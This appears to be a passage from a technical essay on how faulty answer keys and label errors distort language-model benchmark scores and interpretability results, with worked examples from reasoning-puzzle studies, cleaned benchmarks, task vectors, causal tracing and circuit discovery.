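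False labels lower this ceiling, but missing synonyms don't, because a model could in principle always give the listed word. No real model does that, so missing synonyms still lower a real model's $g$. Suppose a list of 100 translation pairs has 4 false labels and another 15 that omit the acceptable synonym a certain model gives. The key's ceiling is 96%, but that model can score at most 81% with acceptable answers.

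### A better model with a lower score

If two models have the same $g$ and the same $b$, the difference between their scores is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (a_1 - a_2)(g - b).$$

The faulty key makes the gap look smaller, but the better model stays ahead as long as $g$ is larger than $b$. People presumably mean this when they say that label errors affect all models equally. Ratios between two runs of one model, such as the one Hendel and colleagues report for task vectors, depend on the same assumption.

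The order can change if $g$ differs between the models. In this example $b$ is zero:

| | Acceptable answers ($a$) | Share of these that the key credits ($g$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Model A makes half as many real mistakes as model B but scores three points lower. B outscores A whenever $g_B/g_A$ is larger than $a_A/a_B$. Here $a_A/a_B$ is 1.06, so B would still have outscored A with $g_B = 0.85$.

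As with the Bulgarian dictionary, a model has a higher $g$ if it happens to use the synonyms, regional words or word forms that the key lists. Formatting also affects $g$, for instance if one model writes *five* and the label is *5*.

A difference in $b$ can have the same effect. Such a difference is most likely when the key and one of the models share a source, such as ChatGPT, and therefore share some mistakes. Suppose two models have $a = 0.90$ and $g = 0.95$, but one has $b = 0.5$ and the other $b = 0$. The first scores 90.5% and the second 85.5%, although they are equally good. Lenient scoring rules, such as first-token scoring, also raise $b$.

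### Why errors in the key matter more for strong models

With $b = 0$, a model loses a share $1 - a$ of the points through its own mistakes and $a(1-g)$ through the key. The key's share of all the lost points is therefore

$$\frac{a(1-g)}{1-ag}.$$

If $g$ is 0.95, errors in the key account for 5% of the points lost by a model with $a = 0.50$, 31% for a model with $a = 0.90$, and 83% for one with $a = 0.99$. Someone who reads the strongest model's "errors" to learn about its weaknesses would mostly be reading mistakes in the key.

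Rankings also become more fragile. A model with $a = 0.50$ needs a $g$ 20% higher to rank above one with $a = 0.60$, while a model with $a = 0.98$ needs a $g$ only about 1% higher to rank above one with $a = 0.99$.

Song and Park cite Akhtar and colleagues (2026), who found that many widely used test sets no longer separate the leading models. Faulty labels are one possible reason. When every $a$ is close to 1, every score is close to $g$, and the remaining differences reflect the models' wording as much as their ability.

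### Scores from 50 items

A score also depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a model would score $s$ on a very large set of similar items, its score on a random sample of $n$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 0.80 on 50 items this is 0.057, so the true value could easily lie anywhere between 69% and 91%.

The estimate of 50 queries per task for Hendel and colleagues comes from their published scores. Of the 252 scores for runs with examples or with a task vector, all but one (0.53 on the previous-letter task) are multiples of 0.02. The scores for the bare runs include values such as 0.19 and 0.03, so those runs probably used more queries. On the letter tasks, 50 queries must repeat some of the alphabet's 26 letters, and repeated letters provide less information than new ones.

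On a 50-item test, the scores of models A and B above would differ by about two points, which is far too small a gap to detect. If the models answered separate samples, each would need about 1,360 items for the gap to reach two standard errors. Fewer might be enough if both answered the same items, because then only the items on which their scores differ matter.

Adding items reduces the sampling error but not the error in the key. With 5,000 items per model, the gap would be nearly four standard errors, so the worse model's higher score would be statistically significant.

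Adding tasks has a similar limit. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina criticise earlier work on task vectors for its small test sets and introduce 3,096 tasks with 30 pairs each. Even if all 30 pairs served as test items, a score of 0.80 on one task would have a standard error of 0.07. The average score over all the tasks would have a standard error of about 0.001. But every task derives from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated. Any mistake that model tended to make could recur in hundreds of tasks, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

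### Puzzles without a solution

A script can also generate questions that nobody could answer. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It used four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. A simulator replayed the model's moves, checked that each was legal, and compared the final position with the goal, so the test needed no list of answers.

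In one of these puzzles, River Crossing, $N$ actors and their $N$ agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds $k$ people. On a bank or in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The researchers used $k = 2$ for two or three pairs and $k = 3$ for more. They sampled each model 25 times at each puzzle size. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which the researchers called a collapse of reasoning.

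Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The general rule is that a solution exists if

$$k \ge 4 \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 2k - 1.$$

A boat for two can therefore take at most three pairs across, and a boat for three at most five. The only correct answer to an impossible puzzle is that it has no solution. The simulator can't give a point for that answer, so $g$ is zero. No legal list of moves reaches the goal, so the simulator can't give a point for any list either, and $b$ is also zero. Every model therefore scores zero on these puzzles, whatever its ability.

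The researchers could have found this out with little computation. A position records which bank each person and the boat are on, so there are at most $2^{2N+1}$ positions for $N$ pairs. With six pairs that is 8,192, and a computer can search them all in well under a second. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes a preliminary analysis of this kind, which confirmed the limits of three and five pairs and showed that a boat for four people was large enough for every number of pairs tested, up to ten.

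Lawsen also writes that models got zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he gives no example of a model recognizing one. Shojaee and colleagues kept only responses in the requested format, which includes a list of moves, so a response that called the puzzle impossible may have been excluded from the sample. If so, the zeros came from models that tried to solve the puzzle anyway, which is a different weakness from the one the test was meant to measure.

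In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. In their reply to critics, they say that larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem and makes it less suitable for testing planning, but they don't say outright that the larger puzzles were impossible. They maintain that their conclusion stands because most models already fail at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. This is a fair defence for the models they tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, typically made its first illegal move around the fourth crossing of a solvable puzzle.

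It is a weaker defence of the broader claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions, with ten runs for each. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, the largest sizes that Shojaee and colleagues had kept.

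So difficulty in this puzzle doesn't simply rise with the number of pairs. A graph of accuracy against $N$ can suggest a steady decline when it actually shows some hard puzzles followed by impossible ones. Even Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say in their discussion that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have many solutions, just after explaining that they have none. They probably meant a boat for four.

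### The other puzzles in the same study

Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, always has a solution, but it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. At that rate, listing the moves for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000, so the highest possible score was again zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

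This correction doesn't affect their main result for the puzzle. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and with eight disks they typically made a wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, it still failed at around eight disks. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. A model can evidently write a program for the solution and still make mistakes when it carries out hundreds of steps itself, so the result depends on which of these two abilities the test is meant to measure.

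Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks, had the opposite fault. According to Lawsen, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Longer solutions got the point despite not meeting the instructions, so $b$ was above zero. A model that followed the instructions also had to solve a much harder problem than the simulator required. The prompt in the revised version no longer asks for the shortest solution.

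*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar collapses on nine puzzles with newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It gives the condition under which a solution exists for the Water Jug puzzle, in which the player measures out an exact amount with two jugs. It gives no such condition for River Crossing, and treats more pairs or a smaller boat simply as more difficult. Readers therefore need to know the number of pairs, $N$, and the boat's capacity, $k$, to interpret a score of zero, although the puzzles used may all have been solvable.

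Their worked example for Water Jug, where the goal is to measure 4 units with jugs that hold 3 and 5, also contains a mistake. The printed solution ends with 2 units in the small jug and 5 in the large one, but the text says the large jug now holds 4. Filling the small jug from the large one would leave 4 units in the large jug.

### Fifteen test sets checked again

The balloon problem with the wrong answer, quoted earlier, comes from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, in which researchers at MIT rechecked all or part of 15 well-known test sets. They wanted to know whether the last few errors of strong models on easy tests were real mistakes or faults in the tests. They call the corrected versions "platinum" benchmarks. For nearly all the sets, they proceeded like this:

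1. Give every question to several leading models.
2. Read every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key.
3. Correct the label if it was wrong, and remove the question if it was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

They didn't read questions on which all the models agreed with the key, so their counts are minimums. To check their judgement, they compared their high-school mathematics labels with an earlier expert review of 100 of the same questions. The two differed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

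The table covers the 14 text sets. The last column shows how much of the models' average error count on the original questions came from faults in the test.

| Test set | Questions checked | Removed or relabelled | Errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 159 | 9 (6%) | 90% |
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 109 | 9 (8%) | 93% |
| MultiArith (several-step arithmetic) | 174 | 6 (3%) | 89% |
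| SVAMP (school arithmetic) | 300 | 30 (10%) | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 (9%) | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 (1%) | 5% |
| Logical deduction (scripted) | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Object counting (scripted) | 200 | 9 (5%) | 24% |
| Navigation (scripted) | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| TabFact (tables) | 200 | 30 (15%) | 75% |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 72 (29%) | 91% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 90 (36%) | 82% |
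| DROP (reading) | 250 | 47 (19%) | 77% |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 (3%) | 10% |

The paper's introduction gives a GSM8K error rate of 5%, but its counts come to 9%. The paper also rejects 352 of 600 questions about images, often because the picture doesn't contain the answer.

Only 9 of the 600 questions (1.5%) in the three script-generated logic sets were faulty, compared with 13% in the other eleven text sets, which people wrote. This doesn't show that scripts are more reliable than people, because the scripted questions concern small, closed worlds in which a program can work out the answer, while many reading questions have more good answers than anyone could list. People also wrote clean questions for Winograd and the high-school mathematics set, and the River Crossing script got every question of a certain size wrong.

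A model can match the key on a faulty question, so a 9% error rate in the key can lower its score by less than nine points. On GSM8K, the models averaged 10.1 errors before the clean-up and 5.2 after it, so on average they missed only about five of the 27 faulty items and matched the key on the rest. On SVAMP they missed about half of the 30 faulty items. A model may match the key because it reads an ambiguous question the same way as whoever wrote it. One GSM8K problem, for instance, asks how many fish two people caught, and the key counts starfish. Some models may also have seen the answers in training, which would raise $b$.

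### What changed after the clean-up

The original scores are reported only as averages over all the models. These averages show that the test sets changed rank, but not which models did. The percentages below follow from the published error counts.

| Test set | Average error rate before | Average error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| Winograd | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| SVAMP | 6.3% | 1.6% |
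| GSM8K | 3.4% | 1.9% |

SQuAD2.0 looked almost three times as hard as Winograd on the original questions, but was slightly easier once the faulty questions were removed. SVAMP and Winograd originally looked about equally hard, but the models made nearly five times as many real errors on Winograd as on SVAMP. Using the original scores to compare reading, arithmetic and the understanding of pronouns would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. Some of the removed questions may have been difficult as well as faulty, which may explain part of the change.

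Cleaning a test set also makes differences between models easier to see. On the cleaned SVAMP questions, OpenAI's o1 made no errors at its highest reasoning setting, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made seven. If each had also been marked wrong on 14 or 15 faulty questions, the average across models, their original scores would have been about 95% and 93%, a two-point gap that readers might well have dismissed as noise.

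The clean-up also showed that about half of the models' remaining errors on GSM8K were real mistakes and the rest came from bad labels. Many people had stopped using the benchmark because they assumed that bad labels caused the remaining errors. In one real mistake, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, and then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. The researchers generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake about 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number, a pattern they might never have noticed among the faulty questions.

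The cleaned sets have their own biases. For the reading questions, the researchers added to the key valid answers that the tested models gave, along with some others they thought of. This raises $g$ for those models, but may raise it less for a later model that words its answers differently.

At least one debatable question also seems to remain. A company pays $600 a month, and employees who have stayed five years get a yearly raise of 10% of their initial salary. Sylvie has just completed her fifth year, and the task is to find her annual salary after three more years. The paper prints the answer as 23, which must be a misprint, since three raises would bring her salary to $9,360. It's unclear from the question whether she gets her first raise on completing the fifth year. If she does, the correct answer is $10,080, which six of the ten models listed as wrong gave.

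## How label errors change claims about mechanisms

A capability test needs an answer key only to mark answers. A study of a model's internals can use the same key at five points: to write the examples in the prompt, to choose which layers or heads to study, to drop items the model gets wrong, to compare the right answer with a wrong one, and to score the final intervention. Label errors have a different effect at each point.

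### Wrong pairs in the prompt

The function-vector experiments give a rough idea of how much wrong examples matter. Todd and colleagues gave models ten example pairs with shuffled answers, so nearly every pair was wrong. On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation, GPT-J still matched the key on 39% of queries, compared with 5.5% when it saw no examples. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reached 52%, compared with 8%. These figures cover only queries that the models got right with correct examples, so shuffling lowered GPT-J's accuracy by about 60 percentage points.

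The models probably recovered part of the task because the shuffled answers were still of the right kind. For example, a prompt full of mismatched French words shows that the next word should be French, but not which word.

Researchers have disagreed about this since 2022. Todd and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by Min, Lyu and colleagues, for the observation that models can guess some tasks from incorrect labels. Yoo, Kim and colleagues took the other side that year in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. The shuffled scores are consistent with both views, since wrong pairs were much better than no pairs and much worse than correct ones. How much correct labels matter probably depends on the task. If every answer is either *positive* or *negative*, even wrong examples show the model all the possible answers.

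Shuffling is also far more severe than the errors in a typical key. If 5% of the labels are false and the errors are scattered, a prompt with ten examples has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong pair, but only a 9% chance of containing two or more.

Systematic errors are more serious than random ones. If a script mislabels the participles in a verb table as past tenses, the experimenter extracts a vector for participles and calls it a past-tense vector. The answer key contains the same mistake, so the error doesn't show up in the scores.

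### Choosing layers, heads and tasks

Hendel and colleagues chose their layer by its accuracy on a development set. A faulty key lowers that accuracy, but if the share of good answers marked correct is the same at every layer, the same layer still scores highest. In all their models, the average over the 18 tasks peaked at a similar intermediate layer, so a few bad labels are unlikely to have affected the choice.

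The choice of heads depends more directly on the labels, because Todd and colleagues rank each head by how much it raises the probability of the gold label. If the label is false, a head that carries the task raises the probability of the true answer instead, which doesn't add to its score. This should lower the scores of all the useful heads by a similar amount and leave their ranking much the same. The ranking for GPT-J also averages over 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, so no single task has much weight.

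A recurring fault in the word list could still put the wrong attention heads in the function vector. If many items have the same input and output, such as *sheep → sheep* or an untranslated *tea → tea*, a head that merely copies the input will score well and may be included. Removing cognates, as Todd's team did, reduces this risk for translation but not for plurals.

The key also influenced which tasks were included. The 18 tasks were those on which GPT-J, given ten examples, did better than a model that always gives the most common answer. A task with a very poor key could fail this test, and the experimenters would conclude that the model can't do the task.

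### Keeping only the items that the model gets right

Many studies of mechanisms apply a correctness filter, because there is little point in studying how a model recalls a fact that it can't produce. As with MQuAKE's chains, the filter removes most false labels but leaves those that match the model's own wrong answers, which are the hardest to notice. It also removes items where the model gave a good answer that the key doesn't list, so the remaining items tend to have one obvious answer.

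To test how much their filter mattered, Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J experiment on all test queries, including those the model got wrong with ten examples. At each layer, the scores with the function vector were nearly the same as before, and slightly lower on a few tasks.

This is reassuring, but the comparison couldn't have revealed much on easy tasks. Let $k$ be the share of queries that the filter keeps, $F$ the score on those queries and $E$ the score on the rest. Dropping the filter changes the score by

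$$(1-k)(E-F).$$

If the filter keeps 90% of the queries, the score can't move by more than ten points, whatever happens on the other 10%.

The comparison also kept a second filter, which took the head outputs that make up the vector only from prompts in which GPT-J ranked the gold label first. The result therefore shows that the choice of test queries matters little for GPT-J, but not how building the vector from unfiltered prompts would change it.

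### Measuring the gold label against a foil

Studies of factual recall often measure how strongly a model prefers the right answer to a foil. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, take both answers from CounterFact. For a prompt $x$, a right answer $a_t$ and a foil $a_f$, they compute

$$\Delta = \ell_x(a_t) - \ell_x(a_f),$$

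where $\ell_x$ is the logit, the score that the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. They then add noise to the subject of the prompt, which lowers $\Delta$, restore one component from a run without noise, and measure how far $\Delta$ recovers.

If the foil happens to be true of the subject, recalling the subject may raise both logits, in which case $\Delta$ will understate the component's effect. Lu and colleagues keep an item only if $\Delta$ is at least 1 without noise and the noise lowers it by at least 0.5. The first condition should remove many such items, because a model that has learned both facts won't give one answer a much higher logit than the other. Both answers also have to be single tokens. To find 256 usable items, the team went through 390 records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral, so the two models have different sets of facts.

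In the same study, one effect depended little on the choice of foil. Qwen3 and Mixtral are mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many subnetworks called experts. Restoring one expert in layer 44 of Qwen3 raised $\Delta$ by 0.463 on average. Of this, 0.394 came from a higher logit for the right answer and 0.069 from a lower logit for the foil, so a different foil would have left 85% of the effect intact. Restoring the expert's output from an unrelated fact changed $\Delta$ by −0.032, which suggests that the expert contributes something specific to each fact.

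But $\Delta$ can improve without the model giving the right answer. The expert made the right answer more probable in 67% of the cases, yet the right answer never became the model's first choice. A large $\Delta$ may also have little to do with recall. Lu and colleagues give the example "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with *Virginia* as the right answer and *Milan* as the foil. A model can get this right by copying the first word of the prompt.

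In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used a similar comparison to pick out a single attention head. Their prompts state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, they calculated how much its output favours *Warsaw*, which the model has memorised, over *London*, which is in the prompt. One head consistently favoured the memorised city. When they multiplied that head's contribution by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time.

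The list may well contain some wrong capitals, but a few couldn't have produced such a large change. With 248 entries, it must include territories as well as countries. Yu and colleagues name "Akrotiri and Dhekelia" as a capital that rarely appears in the training data, but it is a British territory on Cyprus.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Most claims about task vectors compare two runs that share an answer key, so it seems reasonable to expect label errors to cancel. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time with examples in the prompt and 85% of the time with only a task vector. The vector has then preserved 94% of the ability (0.85/0.90). The table shows what an experimenter would measure if the key left out some acceptable answers.

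| Share of acceptable answers that the key credits | Score with examples | Score with the vector | Apparent retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them in both runs | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| 80% in both runs | 72% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% with examples, 75% with the vector | 81% | 64% | 79% |

The errors cancel in the second row but not in the third, where a vector that lost very little of the ability appears to have lost a fifth of it.

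The two rates could easily differ. Ten examples can show the model that the key uses infinitives, British spelling or the masculine form. If the vector conveys "translate into Spanish" but not these conventions, the patched model will give good translations that the key doesn't list, and retention will look too low. Retention will instead look too high if the patched model tends to give plainer words, which are more likely to be in the key.

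Lenient scoring also makes retention look too high, even if the key's error rates are the same in both runs. Suppose the key credits every acceptable answer and half of the unacceptable ones, as first-token scoring might. A run with 90% acceptable answers scores 95%, and one with 60% scores 80%. Retention appears to be 84% (80/95), but the true figure is 67% (60/90).

Hendel and colleagues report that task vectors keep about 80–90% of the normal accuracy. For label errors to explain a loss of 15%, the key would have to credit the patched model's good answers 15% less often than the normal model's, and nobody seems to have measured this. However, the published scores make it possible to compare tasks with different kinds of key. These are the averages for LLaMA 13B:

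| Tasks | Source of the key | Score with examples | Score with the vector | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and lists (6 tasks) | Program | 89.3% | 82.0% | 92% |
| Verb forms, plurals and antonyms (4) | Scraped lists | 90.5% | 88.5% | 98% |
| Facts (4) | CounterFact | 84.5% | 76.0% | 90% |
| Translation (4) | Automatic lookup | 81.5% | 69.5% | 85% |

Translation has the most doubtful key and the lowest retention, as one would expect if missing synonyms hurt the patched runs more. But translation may simply be harder to trigger with one vector. GPT-J's results also show that accuracy can drop a lot with a vector even without label errors. The model retained only 79% on the six letter and list tasks. On converting capitals to lower case, where the key can hardly be wrong, it scored 100% with examples but only 46% with the vector.

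Large effects are less vulnerable to label errors than small differences in retention. In another experiment, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of past tenses but inserted a vector for gerunds. The model then gave the listed gerund 95% of the time. No plausible fault in the key could make a model that answers *went* appear to answer *going*. They also plotted 50 vectors for each task, made from different examples, and each task's vectors formed a separate cluster. The clustering result uses the key only to supply examples, so gaps in the key can't lower a score.

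### Right answers for the wrong reason

Even a perfect answer key shows only whether a model's answer is correct, not how the model reached it. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with *Sweden*, the label is correct whether the model memorised where she was born or guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. An experimenter who assumes that every correct answer comes from memory will be wrong about some of them.

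*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this might happen in CounterFact, a well-known set of facts. The paper that introduced CounterFact had selected 1,209 items that GPT-2 XL gets right and studied them with causal tracing, which adds noise and then restores single states. Lu and colleagues later used the same method. The states that did most to bring back the answer were at the last token of the subject, in the MLP sublayers of the middle layers, which process each position separately. The CounterFact paper concluded that these sublayers recall the fact.

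Saynova and colleagues looked for two kinds of cue in these items. They tested for cues in the wording by replacing the subject with a word like "He" or "It" and checking whether the answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens. They tested for cues in a name by asking the model in which city or country the name is common, and again checking the top ten for the answer. They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether GPT-2 XL was likely to have memorised anything about the subject. The counts in the table are derived from their figures.

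| Items that GPT-2 XL gets right | Number |
|---|---|
| Cue in the wording only | 335 |
| Cue in the name only | 155 |
| Both cues | 20 |
| No cue found, but an obscure subject | 193 |
| No cue found, and a better-known subject | 478 |
| No cue found, apparently no page-view figure | 28 |
| Total | 1,209 |

The model may therefore have used a cue, usually from the wording, in 510 cases. Obscure subjects appear in 365 items, 172 of which also contain a cue. Only 478 items, or 40%, pass both checks.

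These numbers are rough and could be too high or too low. The top-ten rule flags an item whenever a cue could have led to the answer, even if the model has also memorised the fact. For example, a model may have memorised where Lindgren was born and also associate her name with Sweden. The name test flagged 175 of the 205 items to which it applied, or 85% (92.5% in the paper), so it may be picking up a general association between names and countries. The tests also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL couldn't have memorised anything about invented subjects, yet the team found 1,771 answers about them that the model gave consistently and that neither test could explain.

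Some of the 478 answers may also be lucky guesses. Saynova and colleagues identify guesses by asking for the same fact in several ways, but this set has only one prompt per fact.

The correctness filter makes the problem worse. Suppose a model doesn't know people's religions and always completes "is affiliated with the religion of" with *Islam*. The filter drops the people for whom this is wrong and keeps the Muslims, so all the remaining items look like recalled facts. GPT-2 XL did something close to this. In some items with that wording, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely, and the answer to all of those items was *Islam*. The wording can also give the answer away, as in "professionally plays the sport of ice", which almost any reader would complete with *hockey*.

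The check also found eight ordinary label errors in prompts that contain the word "not". One prompt, about the language used by Louis Bonaparte, ends with "is not the language of the", and the key lists *French*. These errors arose because a script let the model add a few words after the template before answering. The added words reversed the meaning, but the script kept the original label.

### What causal tracing finds for each kind of answer

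To test whether the distinction matters, Saynova and colleagues built a dataset, PRISM, with separate samples for recall, cues, guesswork and ordinary text. They ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts of each kind. In a second experiment, they prevented the last position in the prompt from attending to the subject and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. The results are for GPT-2 XL.

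| Kind of answer | How the team found examples | States that restore the answer | Fall in probability without access to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Well-known subjects; the right answer is among the model's top three for at least five wordings; no cue found | Middle MLP sublayers at the last token of the subject | 80% |
| Cue | Invented subjects; the same answer for at least five wordings; one kind of cue found | No position stands out | Little or none |
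| Guesswork | Obscure subjects; the answer appears for only one wording | Late layers at the last token of the prompt | 40% |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word isn't a fact | Late layers at the last token of the prompt | 7% |

The recall samples support the original conclusion about the middle layers more clearly than CounterFact did, but the other samples don't support it. When the team mixed recall, cues and guesswork in equal parts, the average resembled the result for recall alone, even though two thirds of the prompts were of the other kinds. An experimenter who sees only the average could therefore attribute a mechanism to many answers that didn't involve it.

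The pattern for a single prompt contains more information than the average. A small classifier given only the causal-tracing results correctly identified which of the four kinds a prompt belonged to 72–78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for random guessing. Results for Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters were much the same as for GPT-2 XL.

The samples differ in more than the process behind the answer, though. All the cue samples use invented subjects such as "Serok Nuvrome", so their results may partly reflect how a model handles names it has never seen. Many of the guesses are wrong, while the recalled answers are all correct. The results also changed somewhat when Saynova and colleagues used prompts on which the model was less certain. A more direct test would trace the 510 and the 478 CounterFact items separately, but they don't do this. They acknowledge that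 reproducing the old result with a mixture doesn't prove that the old result came from a mixture.

### One vector and two-way tasks

A low score for a task vector can also reflect a real limit of the method. Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example, which the model forms by blending the examples in the prompt. From one such example, a simplified transformer learns a matrix of the form $W = uv^\top$, which turns every input into a multiple of $u$.

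A two-way task such as *a → A, B → b* needs a matrix that maps each word to its partner and back:

$$Wx = y \quad\text{and}\quad Wy = x.$$

Both $x$ and $y$ must then be multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to $y$ gives $c^2x$, which must equal $x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single blended example can therefore handle copying ($y = x$) and pure reversal ($y = -x$), but no other two-way task.

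Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on LLaMA 7B. The figures are shares of answers that match the key, and the one-way columns give results for the direction named in the first column.

| Task | One way, ten examples | One way, vector | Two ways, ten examples | Two ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
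| Present to past | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The first row is the most informative because the key is almost certainly correct. With the vector, the model gave the right letter but not reliably in the right case, so it scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two exceptions fit the theory. On copying letters, the model scored 98% with the vector and 100% with ten examples, and on antonyms it scored 73% and 83%.

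The other rows are harder to interpret. Even with ten examples, the model got only about half of the two-way translations and past tenses right. Few dictionaries or verb lists pair every word with exactly one other word, so faulty labels may have contributed to these low scores.

There is also less evidence for the explanation, that one vector acts like one example, than for the failure itself. If the explanation is right, several vectors should help. Dong and colleagues tested prompts with one to four examples, inserting a separate vector at every arrow instead of only at the last. On two-way tasks, this raised LLaMA 13B's average score by just one or two percentage points.

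This limit also does not explain the 80–90% retention in the earlier suite. Nearly all the tasks that Hendel and colleagues used run in one direction, and a single vector handles the main exception, antonyms, fairly well.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing the same word pairs in one direction and in both, and marking each set of answers with both the original key and a list of all acceptable answers. If the key is causing the gap between examples and vector, the gap should shrink when the full list is used, even for one-way tasks. If a single vector can't represent two-way tasks, the gap should remain and appear mainly when both directions are mixed. The answers marked wrong should also differ, with a faulty key leading to acceptable answers being marked wrong, such as *complex* for *difficult*, and a limited vector producing answers in the wrong direction, such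 as *a* for *a*.

### Circuits that change with the examples

Some researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. An algorithm typically starts with the whole network and removes every connection that makes little difference on a set of examples. Two studies from 2026 show that the resulting circuit can depend heavily on the choice of examples.

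Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model receives a series of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the first series again, and has to continue that series. A program generates each sequence and its correct answer together, so label errors play no part. The team sorted words into four groups by how common they are in the training data and added a fifth, mixed group. They searched for circuits three times per group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

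The circuits for rare words and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But a circuit found with one group generally worked on the others too, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with fresh words from the same group also gave different circuits. The algorithm seems to pick one of many sets of connections that work equally well, so the differences between circuits may not mean that the model copies rare words in a different way.

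To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that used different components, and the method detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed very small differences or differences within components.

If someone corrects an answer key and then finds a different circuit, the label errors did not necessarily cause the change. Replacing correct items with other correct items can also change the circuit. A fair comparison should repeat the search several times with each key and check whether circuits differ more between keys than between searches with the same key. It should also test each circuit on the examples used to find the other.

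Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to find the parts of a circuit that don't depend on a few examples. They delete examples at random, run the search on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component counts as certified if it is in the circuit, or out of it, in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If they delete each example with probability $p$, then with high statistical confidence the decision about that component stays the same after any

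$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the set, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one example. On language tasks with GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

Correcting a wrong label replaces one example, so the guarantee also covers up to $r$ label errors. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, $r$ is only 5, and each search uses only about a tenth of the examples, or about six pairs for a task with 60. A script that mislabels every verb of a certain kind can easily make more than five errors, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

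## Checks that find wrong labels, and what each one misses

The guarantee for a certified circuit covers only a handful of label errors, so anyone who relies on it needs to know roughly how many errors the key contains. For a task with 60 pairs, the easiest way to find out is to read them all, which takes ten minutes at ten seconds a pair. For longer lists, people use checks that take less effort. The table compares six of them and gives roughly how much effort each takes for a list of 500 pairs.

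| Check | Cost | Faults it can find | Faults it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 100, read by a fluent judge | 15 minutes to 2 hours | False labels, missing answers, undetermined inputs, off-target pairs | Rare faults, conflicts between entries, scoring faults |
| Scripted tests | An hour or so of programming | Conflicts between entries, copied words, many scoring faults | False labels and missing answers that break no rule |
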